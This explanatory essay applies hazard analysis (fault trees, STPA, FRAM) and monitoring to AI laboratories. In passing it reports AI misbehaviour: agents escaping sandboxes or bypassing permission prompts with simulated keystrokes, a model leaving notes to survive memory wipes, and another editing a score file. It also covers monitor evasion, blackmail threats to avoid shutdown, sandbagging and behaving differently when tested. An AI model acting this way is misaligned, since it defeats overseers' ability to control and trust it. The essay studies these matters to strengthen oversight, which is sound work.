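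The numbers come from records of many similar valves and controllers. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a newer method, say the arithmetic also requires that parts fail independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and fail at random with a stable probability. They think these assumptions are accurate enough for electromechanical machines, but not for software or people. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) similarly argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on an incomplete account of why accidents happen.

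Older methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) still suit much of what an AI laboratory runs. An FMEA of a test network would list a missing firewall rule as a possible failure, which is useful because many AI incidents begin with ordinary mistakes.

But even for hardware, an estimated rate can be badly wrong when the technology is new. The manufacturer of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. At that rate, fifty aircraft flying 12 hours a day would have one such failure about every 46 years, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

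### A fault tree with an unknown rate

Suppose that a laboratory wants to measure how well an agent can break into computers. It builds a closed network of practice machines and lets the agent attack them. Before starting, the safety team wants to know how likely it is that a run will end in an attack on a real company. The team draws a small fault tree with made-up but plausible numbers, in which all three of these things must happen:

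- The agent aims at an address outside the practice network (probability 0.05 per run).
- The network block does not hold, because either someone configured it wrongly (0.01) or the agent finds a way round a correctly configured block (q, unknown).
- The automatic stop does not work (0.1).

The probability of an outside attack per run is then 0.05 × (0.01 + 0.99q) × 0.1. The only unknown is q, and the result depends heavily on it.

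| Chance q that the agent gets round a correct block | Chance of an outside attack per run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 1,800 |
| 1 | 1 in 200 |

Over 1,000 runs, the laboratory should expect between 0.05 and 5 outside attacks, a range too wide to base a decision on. It could try to measure q, but by the 3/n rule for clean records, it would need about 300 attempts with no success to show that q is below 0.01. If the agent makes an attempt in only 5% of runs, that would take about 6,000 runs, and a new model would need another 6,000 or so.

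The tree's estimates also depend on the safeguards failing independently. An agent that can get round the block may be able to disable the automatic stop as well. If it can always do both, and q is 0.1, the chance of an outside attack rises from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 200. Worse, a team that had never imagined an agent getting round a correct block would have left q out, and its tree would have given 1 in 20,000 with no sign that anything was missing.

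Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected probabilities for similar reasons. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. There is no agreed way to divide this into steps, there have been no past catastrophes, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature.

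A fault tree can be useful even if its total can't be trusted. In this one, q matters only while the practice network has some path to the internet. If the laboratory physically disconnects the network, it no longer needs to know how good the agent is at getting round a firewall, although it still has to consider other ways the agent could get out.

### Reliable systems that cause harm

Fault trees and FMEA start with something that fails, but a system can also cause harm while every part does what its designers intended. In *Safety-III*, Leveson gives the example of firing a gun in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Safety depends on the surroundings, so examining the gun alone cannot establish whether firing it is safe.

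Leveson, an MIT engineer, argues that HRO researchers confuse reliability with safety. She adds that most major accidents happen while the system is operating very reliably. The dispute is partly about words, because HRO researchers use "reliable" to mean that an organisation avoids catastrophes. But an AI company could easily make the mistake she describes by treating a model's high success rate on its tasks as evidence that the model is safe.

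The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how harm can occur without a failure. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines on landing, which it detected using sensors in the legs. Engineers knew that the sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody put this in the software's requirements. The software was also running earlier than planned, because its programmers wanted to spread the processor's work more evenly. It read the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The 787's software also had unsafe requirements. Smoke from a battery could not leave the cabin area because the fault had also cut power to the ventilation valves, yet Leveson notes in conference slides that the software had met all its requirements.

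Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the same distinction to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They warn that a model may work exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Suppose training has rewarded an agent for finding hidden passwords by any available route. If the quickest route runs through a real company's server, the agent can do its job very reliably and commit a crime. An agent that crashes in half its runs is much less reliable, but may never hurt anyone.

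### Byrnes on engineering without a specification

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, doubts that developers of general-purpose AI can simply adopt the methods used to build dependable machines. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe spacecraft. He wrote *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* in response to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" ever made by smart people.

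As Byrnes describes it, high-reliability engineering starts from a specification. His colleagues knew that a component had to output a certain measurement at fixed intervals, within stated limits of error and in a stated range of conditions. They also had a model of how the component worked that predicted its performance in detail. Even when a component passed a test, its measurements had to match the predictions, because a mismatch could reveal something the engineers had overlooked.

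Byrnes argues that nobody can write such a specification for an AI that does open-ended work. His example is an AI that could found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how Bezos should run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. People would want such an AI because it could work out things they had not.

Byrnes argues that if a developer specifies only what an AI must not do, a capable AI will find loopholes in the literal wording, however long the list. If the AI must instead follow the spirit of the rules, "Don't do bad things" is as good as 300 pages of rules, and nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys either.

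Byrnes still thinks developers need the older practices. The solar probe's instrument had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and he thinks advanced AI will likewise have to behave well the first time it has a chance to seize power irreversibly. In his view, this requires at a bare minimum deep understanding, tests that engineers can compare with detailed predictions, and scrupulous attention to detail. The specification would presumably describe the AI's motives or disposition, since nobody can list its actions. He says he does not know how to write such a specification and thinks the field is nowhere near doing so.

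Some of Byrnes's readers were more optimistic. One pointed out that laboratories already write long specifications of how chatbots should behave, and another suggested aiming for 99.99% success on narrow tasks. Byrnes accepted that companies might reach that success rate, but compared it to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track before driving it fast in cold rain. Without a deep understanding of the car, nobody could use the track test to predict how it would handle in the rain.

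His argument applies most strongly to AI that invents its own tasks. A security evaluation is narrower, and the laboratory can list exactly which machines the agent may attack. It still cannot specify how the agent should attack them, because the evaluation tests whether the agent can find attacks that nobody has thought of.

Another reader recommended system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which requires analysts to specify only the outcomes they want to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them. If lightning must not strike a device, for example, engineers should treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent, even though they cannot control the lightning. A laboratory can use STPA to analyse everything around the AI while Byrnes's problem of making the AI itself trustworthy remains unsolved.

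### STPA for an agent that runs a security evaluation

In STPA, analysts treat safety as a problem of control. They ask who or what is supposed to keep the system within safe limits, and how that control could be inadequate even if nothing breaks. The laboratory with the practice network could apply the method's four steps as follows.

First, the analysts list the losses that nobody with a stake in the system would accept. Here these might be harm to an outside organisation (L1), a leak of the laboratory's confidential data (L2), and a wrong measurement of the model's ability (L3), which could lead the company to release the model with weak safeguards. They then list the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss if conditions outside it were unfavourable:

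- H1: The agent can reach machines outside the practice network (L1, L2).
- H2: The agent holds passwords or permissions that the evaluation does not require (L1, L2).
- H3: The recorded score does not reflect what the model can do (L3).

"The firewall breaks" does not belong on this list, because it is only one possible cause of H1 and could distract the analysts from others. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since analysts need to say what makes the state unsafe. They suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint. For H1, the agent must not be able to reach outside machines, and if it does reach one, someone must detect this and stop the agent before it does damage.

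The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The diagram for this evaluation has at least four controllers.

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of evaluations | Test engineer | Approve the run, set the permitted targets | A summary after the run |
| Test engineer | Agent and its network access | Start or stop the run, open or close internet access | Live logs and alerts |
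| Automatic monitor | Agent | Pause the run | A copy of the agent's commands |
| Agent | Practice machines | Scan a machine, run an attack | Output from the machine |

Just drawing the diagram can expose flaws. In this one, the head of evaluations learns nothing until the run is over, and the agent gets no signal showing whether a machine belongs to the practice network. The analysts also write down what each controller believes about the system. For example, the test engineer may believe that the network is sealed, and will interpret the logs on that assumption.

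Third, the analysts check every command for unsafe control actions, meaning circumstances in which giving or withholding the command would lead to a hazard. They consider four possibilities.

| What can go wrong with a command | Example from the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the situation requires it | The monitor does not pause the run when the agent contacts an outside machine (H1). |
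| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | The engineer opens internet access during a task that does not require it (H1). |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The engineer stops the run after the agent has broken into an outside machine (H1). |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The engineer leaves internet access open after the necessary download has finished (H1). |

Each entry has to describe the circumstances that make an action hazardous. The agent's job is to attack the practice machines, so "The agent runs an attack" is useless as an entry. The entry should specify an attack on a machine that is not on the list of permitted targets, which is what the laboratory has to prevent.

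Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe control action might happen. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a formal procedure for this, designed partly to help reviewers find gaps, which Carlucci and colleagues summarise in four questions. Applied to the stop that comes too late, they might produce these scenarios:

1. The engineer has correct information but does not act on it in time. The outside address is visible in the log, but the engineer mistakes it for a practice machine, because the team made those look realistic. Alternatively, company rules require a manager's approval and the manager is asleep.
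2. The information is wrong or late. The monitor examines each session only after the session has ended.
3. The engineer gives the right command but it does not reach the agent. It shuts down the program that started the agent, while a copy that the agent launched on another machine carries on.
4. The command reaches the agent, but the harm continues. The agent stops, while code that it left on the outside machine keeps running.

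Each of the four scenarios suggests a different fix, and improving the firewall alone would solve none of the problems. The laboratory could label practice machines unmistakably, let the engineer stop a run without asking permission, monitor sessions as they happen, or cut off the whole network instead of one program.

### What STPA finds and what it misses

In most of these scenarios, no component has failed. The approval rule works as written, and a monitor designed to read finished sessions does that. An analyst could add "stop comes too late" to a fault tree, which can hold any cause someone has thought of. STPA's advantage is that it makes analysts ask about timing, missing information and mistaken beliefs for every command.

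The evidence that STPA outperforms older methods is encouraging but comes largely from its supporters. Leveson, who developed STPA, and Thomas say that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. Psych Safety's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies* reports that guidance from the UN's civil aviation agency scored seven methods against seven principles of systems thinking, and that only STPA and a method called FRAM satisfied them all. But STPA is based on systems thinking, so its high score is unsurprising.

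*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part time for five months on an STPA of one of the company's services. By Google's own estimate, finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial concerned service reliability, but the effort was small enough for any frontier laboratory to repeat.

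Leveson and Thomas say their list of four ways a command can be unsafe is provably complete, but this guarantee covers only the commands on the diagram. If nobody suspects that the agent could persuade an employee to open the firewall, the diagram will have no line from the agent to that employee, and the analysts will not ask what might go wrong there. In the Hugging Face incident, a diagram that showed the agents as isolated would have left out the messages they exchanged. Carlucci and colleagues also cite Anthropic's records of its Mythos Preview model, which once got past permission prompts by using a script to simulate keystrokes, a route few analysts would have included in the diagram in advance.

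Analysts can reduce this problem by asking what else each permitted action could achieve. Mylius analysed a research agent whose memory the laboratory wipes between tasks. By examining the design, he realised that the agent could use its ordinary access to stored files to leave itself notes that would survive the wipe. He did not have to wait for a model to do this. But analysts can only ask this question about actions they know the agent can take.

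Analysts also cannot use STPA to determine how likely a scenario is, because they assume the worst conditions throughout. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework covers only one simple control arrangement during operation, and does not yet deal fully with groups of agents or with AI that changes its own training. It is also not a method for giving an AI good goals. They leave open whether such an analysis could work for an AI as capable as a person at everything.

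### Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of coding agents

Mylius found that the frontier companies' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. Carlucci and colleagues tried to show what systematic methods would reveal. They considered a typical frontier laboratory whose agents write and run code for its own staff, and reconstructed its safeguards from public documents such as risk reports, model documentation and laws. These safeguards included automated monitoring, human review of code and limits on what agents can access.

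Analysts first examined the published plans using STECA, a method for checking a system's description for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback before studying how the system runs. They found about 50 points where the plans were incomplete or open to question. The plans describe access controls and monitoring in some detail, but don't say who should carry out four governance tasks, including assessing catastrophic risk and pausing or restricting a model. They authorise a senior safety officer to allow internal use of a model before a full audit, but name nobody with the matching authority to reduce its use. A company may have assigned these tasks privately, but an outsider cannot tell.

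The STPA covered six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. The researchers describe how safety staff might then shut an agent down too late because a warning waits in a queue or an internal procedure takes too long. OpenAI has reported a 30-minute delay in reviewing its internal coding agents, which is long enough for an agent to do a great deal.

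The researchers also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to look for ways that ordinary variations in work could combine to cause harm even if every control works as designed. Over several months, staff might grant agents extra permissions, delete alerts that never catch anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agents write more code. Each decision could be reasonable, but all of them weaken control. The researchers think reviewers may also read an agent's explanation first and then check only that the code matches it. As agents write more of the company's tests and documentation, reviewers may come to judge the agents' work by standards that the agents wrote.

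These findings are possibilities, and the researchers did not confirm that any of them happens at a particular company. FRAM requires observing how people actually work, but the researchers relied on descriptions of how people are supposed to work. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and accept that other analysts might produce a different list. They do not rank their findings because the data needed to do so are not public. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent deliberately trying to evade its monitors.

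Even so, the analysis is useful to a laboratory, because tests of the model alone would not reveal these problems. Staff with access to internal records could check many of the findings directly by counting the permission exceptions and noting their age, measuring the time from alert to intervention, and comparing the amount of code awaiting review with the number of reviewers.

### Searching for failures that nobody has listed

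Laboratories can supplement hazard analysis with methods that start from an attacker, a model or an imagined disaster. One of these is threat modelling, in which analysts choose a harm and work out the steps that could lead to it. It works best when attackers have left records. Carlucci and colleagues note that the non-profit SaferAI estimated risks from AI-assisted cyber attacks by drawing on a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques and decades of intelligence about their use. No such catalogue exists for loss of control, so a threat model of it depends much more on the analysts' imagination.

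Red teaming relies less on imagination, because people or programs actually attack the system. The attack that exposed KataGo's weakness at Go is good evidence that red teaming can reveal a hidden flaw, but repairing that flaw does not make a system safe. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of defending Go programs. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them. Byrnes similarly observes that nobody has yet built a language model that users cannot trick into breaking its rules. A successful attack proves that a hazard exists, but there may still be a hazard when attacks fail, because the team may have lacked the time or tools to find it.

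Capability elicitation is the attempt to draw out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, more attempts or extra training on the task. It addresses H3 in the worked example, because a model may score badly on a test that does not bring out its full ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough, but the method was less reliable without them, which is a serious limitation when a model's abilities exceed those of the testers. The researchers had also hidden the abilities themselves, so they knew what to look for. Elicitation might be harder with a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.

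In a pre-mortem, team members imagine that their project has ended in disaster, and each writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise in a 2007 article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. It takes little effort and makes it easier for junior staff to voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. The experimental support is limited. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people offered more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened, but a longer list is not necessarily more accurate. A pre-mortem also can't reveal hazards that nobody in the team can think of.

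A pre-mortem is most useful before the team has settled on a design, while red teaming and elicitation require a working model. Analysts should add the findings from all these methods to the STPA. If a red team finds that the agent can send messages through a shared calendar, for example, the analysts should add the calendar to the control structure and ask their four questions about it. An auditor can check this by looking for a few red-team findings on the current control structure diagram.

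## Monitoring a system whose reasoning cannot be fully inspected

A hazard analysis lists the states a laboratory should avoid, and somebody has to notice when the system approaches one while agents are working. This is sensitivity to operations in practice, and US Navy crews call it "having the bubble". The officer who has the bubble knows which aircraft are in the air, which are low on fuel and what is blocking the deck, and can say what should happen in the next few minutes. If something else happens, the officer looks for the reason, even when no alarm has sounded.

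To do this, the officer needs instruments that show the true state of the system and enough understanding to predict what it will do next. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators lacked both for more than two hours.

### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out. The operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the control system was sending the valve a signal to open.

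Cooling water was escaping through the valve, but no instrument measured how much water covered the core. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. That level was high because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. They had been trained to treat a high level as a sign of too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

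Barkett and colleagues emphasise that the operators had trained for the anomalies they expected, but not for this combination. Some readings pointed to the open valve. The pipe behind it was hot, for example, but the valve had been leaking before the accident and the staff were used to high temperatures there. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, which made it harder to identify the important ones. The leak ended when a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing a backup valve.

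A presidential commission published a detailed account seven months later. Its investigators had drawings of the plant and records of pressures and temperatures. Because water at a given pressure boils at a known temperature, they could work out when steam had formed and why the pressuriser had filled. Engineers learnt the full extent of the damage only in the 1980s, when they could lower cameras into the core, but they understood the sequence of events well before then. Although the operators had misunderstood what was happening, investigators could establish it afterwards, and the industry could use their findings to make repairs such as panel lights that show a valve's actual position.

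### Complete readings without an explanation

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time so that the network's outputs score better. People write the training procedure and choose the data, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Engineers therefore have no equivalent of a cooling system's design drawings to show them what particular weights do.

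Engineers at an AI laboratory can run the same text through the same weights again and read every intermediate number, whereas investigators at Three Mile Island waited years to get a camera inside the reactor. But the engineers have no theory of deep learning that explains a model's behaviour the way physics explains a reactor's, so they can know everything that happened in the computation and still be unable to say why the model deleted a file.

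A watch team that cannot fully inspect an agent's reasoning can partly compensate by predicting its actions. Before a task starts, the team can write down which machines the agent should contact, which files it should change and roughly how long the work should take. Any departure then needs an explanation, even if it looks harmless. This works well for routine jobs, but in open-ended research a useful surprise and a dangerous one may look alike at first, so laboratories try to observe more than actions.

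### Outputs and actions

Logs of actions are the most reliable evidence, because the machines an agent uses can record its commands without relying on the agent's own account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors all of the model's tool use outside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers or users intend. Inside the company, OpenAI monitors the full record of each task, including the model's written reasoning.

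When serious misbehaviour is rare, even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agents carry out 1 million tasks a day and 10 involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the other tasks will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real. People who review that many alerts may start to skim them, much as the staff at Three Mile Island got used to high temperature readings from a pipe. A laboratory can test its reviewers by adding staged incidents to the alerts and counting how many they catch.

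An agent's actions can be ambiguous or reveal a problem too late. An agent that reads a password file may need the password for its task or may be about to misuse it, and the harm may have begun by the time its next command shows which. If the agent writes down its plan before acting, the watch team has a chance to intervene.

### Chain of thought

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, their chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can read this text and flag worrying passages. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that such a monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that a laboratory should first check that its monitor is running.

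Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for this kind of monitoring and propose a measurement for each.

| Condition | How it can fail | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its reasoning down and needs to do so for hard problems. | It does more of the work internally. | Whether qualified outsiders can read the raw text and check the relevant parts of the model's design |
| People can read the text. | The language drifts into shorthand or odd usage. | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 |
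| The text reflects the computation behind the answer. | The model produces a plausible justification for an answer it had already reached. | Scores on several different tests of faithfulness |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour. | The monitor is too weak, or biased reasoning in the text misleads it. | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
| Reading the text adds something to watching actions. | The text is too poor to help, or monitoring of actions has caught up. | Detection rates with and without the text |

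The third condition is the hardest to check, because readable text can still be misleading. Researchers can plant a hint in a question, such as a note recommending a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a real cause. Researchers can also delete or alter part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes accordingly. If they reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and performance drops, the model was relying on something in the exact wording that an ordinary reader could not see. Davies and Bearman recommend a set of such tests because no single one detects every problem.

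*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes monitoring failures in Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, on problems too hard for it to solve without writing its reasoning down. Some researchers had hoped that monitoring would be dependable on such problems. Larger models may behave differently, but a laboratory should not assume that reasoning is informative because the model needs it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a series of links from computation to text, from text to monitor and, for agents, from reasoning to action. Each link has its own limits, and a high legibility score is not evidence about the other links.

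### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 with a warning that its chain of thought was less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had measured how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's description of the two kinds of test. OpenAI did not change the signals that the monitors received in one kind, and gave the model an incentive to avoid detection in the other.

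The monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model fell in the standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that it was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths, even when monitors had the full context. Comparing the models at each length is useful because a model that writes less gives a monitor less to read. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors in the adversarial tests.

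OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI says that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

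Astra may well be the better-behaved model, but a monitor would also raise fewer flags if the model's text revealed less. Halving the flags is therefore weaker evidence of better behaviour than it would be if monitorability had stayed the same. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by having people investigate a random sample of unflagged tasks from both models, using records of actions as well as the reasoning. The company concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

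Astra's design may be part of the cause. Press reports said the model uses a looped transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning before it writes anything. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until a model's reasoning became completely opaque.

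Other laboratories have reported similar problems. Google DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman found that no company reports all five of their measurements, although each is reported by at least one. The companies use different tests and mostly private data, so outsiders cannot yet rank their models by monitorability.

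### Internal representations

A laboratory can also look inside the model. At each layer, the model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens to turn these lists into words.

They calculated how a small change to the numbers at one layer would affect the model's final layer, at that point in the text and at later points. They averaged this effect over 1,000 varied texts to remove whatever was peculiar to one of them. In symbols, the average for layer ℓ is

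J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t,

where h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t in the text, h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer and position t′, and E is the average over texts and positions. To read a particular list, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every word in its vocabulary. The top words are those that the list makes the model more likely to say at some point, whether or not it ever says them.

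The researchers then checked whether these representations affect the model's answers. When Anthropic's Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers "8" without writing "spider", but "spider" appears in the lens partway through. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". The answer would not have changed if the pattern had merely accompanied the reasoning.

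Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learnt that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns and reran the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour had apparently depended partly on recognising that the situation was staged.

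The intervention revealed a possible weakness that the original test result did not show, but it does not prove that Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail anyone in real use. The scenario was artificial, and suppressing the "fictional" pattern might have disturbed other judgements. A useful control would be to suppress unrelated patterns of similar strength and see whether blackmail also appears.

Gurnee and colleagues describe their tool as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single token, the word or word fragment that a model handles as one unit. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. The patterns it detects make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and although they matter most for multi-step reasoning, much of the model's processing happens outside them. The tool also produces a list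 of words, which does not show what the model plans to do. "Manipulation" might refer to what the model is doing or to what it has noticed in somebody else's email. The tool gives people a new way to monitor a model, but nobody yet knows everything that can affect its readings.

### Why tests may not predict use

Robinson worried about evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It makes even accurate observations of a test harder to interpret, because the system may behave differently in use. When engineers test a valve, they can raise the pressure if it is too low, and the valve cannot recognise the test.

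Software can make a machine behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the rule, so investigators could look for it in the code. A language model may acquire such a rule in training without anyone intending it, and nobody can find it by reading the weights line by line.

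*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. Each model read 746 records of interactions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose. The study scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

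These scores show what models can do when asked directly, not how often they consider the question unprompted, and they depend on the models answering honestly. The real interactions came from public collections, which may differ from a company's own traffic. Recognition could also depend partly on writing style, because the identity of the model that produced a real interaction explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

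Models sometimes say in their chain of thought that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. They also cite evidence that reasoning about tests emerged in OpenAI's o3 model during training meant only to improve its abilities. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

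The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI added or removed remarks about testing in models' chains of thought. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed how often the models took covert actions. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Both results could be right if what a model writes is a poor guide to what it has recognised. The size of the effect probably varies between models, so each laboratory has to measure it in its own models.

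Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, the laboratory will observe misbehaviour in 0.1% of them. If it wrongly suspects a test in 5% of real tasks, the rate in use will be 0.95%, more than nine times as high. Running more tests would make the laboratory's estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate in use. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, since a model might act recklessly in a simulation because nobody would be hurt.

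*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A high reliability organisation would find that decision familiar, since an inspector who does not trust a gauge should not sign off on its reading.

### Interpretability audits

Laboratories need to add tasks that no reactor operator has had to perform, such as auditing the model's internal representations before release and after any surprising behaviour. The auditors can look for signs that the model has recognised a test, suppress them and run the test again. They can also check whether its internal activity fits its stated reasons. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The auditors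 could have found the edit from the log alone, but the word "manipulation" in the lens gave them some evidence about intent.

A laboratory needs models with known flaws to test whether an audit works. Anthropic's researchers used the lens on a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. The lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's responses to ordinary requests, but nothing similar in an unmodified model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* offers a comparable check for unspoken recognition of tests. It uses a model with a marker that supplies the correct label for each prompt, so researchers can compare a detection method's results with those labels.

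The strictest test of an auditing method is a blind trial. One team plants flaws in some models and leaves others alone, and a second team audits them all without knowing which is which. The laboratory counts both the flaws found and the false alarms. If the auditors find 9 of 10 planted flaws but also flag 8 of 10 sound models, their method is almost useless. Even a good score may overstate how well the method works, because a planted flaw could be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

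### Keeping the chain of thought away from graders

During reinforcement learning, a program or another model grades each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader has access to the chain of thought and penalises suspicious passages, the model can improve its score either by behaving better or by leaving those passages out. Davies and Bearman warn that this pressure may teach a model to hide bad intentions without changing what it does. Training away worrying chains of thought can therefore make them useless for detecting the problems they had revealed.

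A laboratory should therefore let monitors read a model's chain of thought but keep it from graders. The text can still reach graders by accident, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists such leaks among several causes of lost monitorability. Checking for them is ordinary engineering, and here the older industries' habits apply directly. Staff can save exactly what each grader received and search it for passages of reasoning. In a trial run, they can also insert a unique, meaningless phrase into some chains of thought and check whether it appears in the grader's input.

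Monitorability can decline even if no reasoning text leaks to the grader. The same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training pressure on the answer can change the reasoning. A badly chosen reward can also reduce monitorability. The laboratory should run the same monitorability tests before, during and after training. A decline would show that something is wrong, but staff might have to vary the reward, the grader and the model's design separately to find the cause.

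### Comparing tests with real use

A laboratory can also test a model in conditions closer to real use, much as a car's exhaust can be measured on the road. It can take real conversations or tasks, remove the old model's last response and have the new model produce another. The setting then contains fewer clues that it is a test. OpenAI's Codex simulation also used tasks from the work of OpenAI's own staff, which are likely to be more realistic than invented ones.

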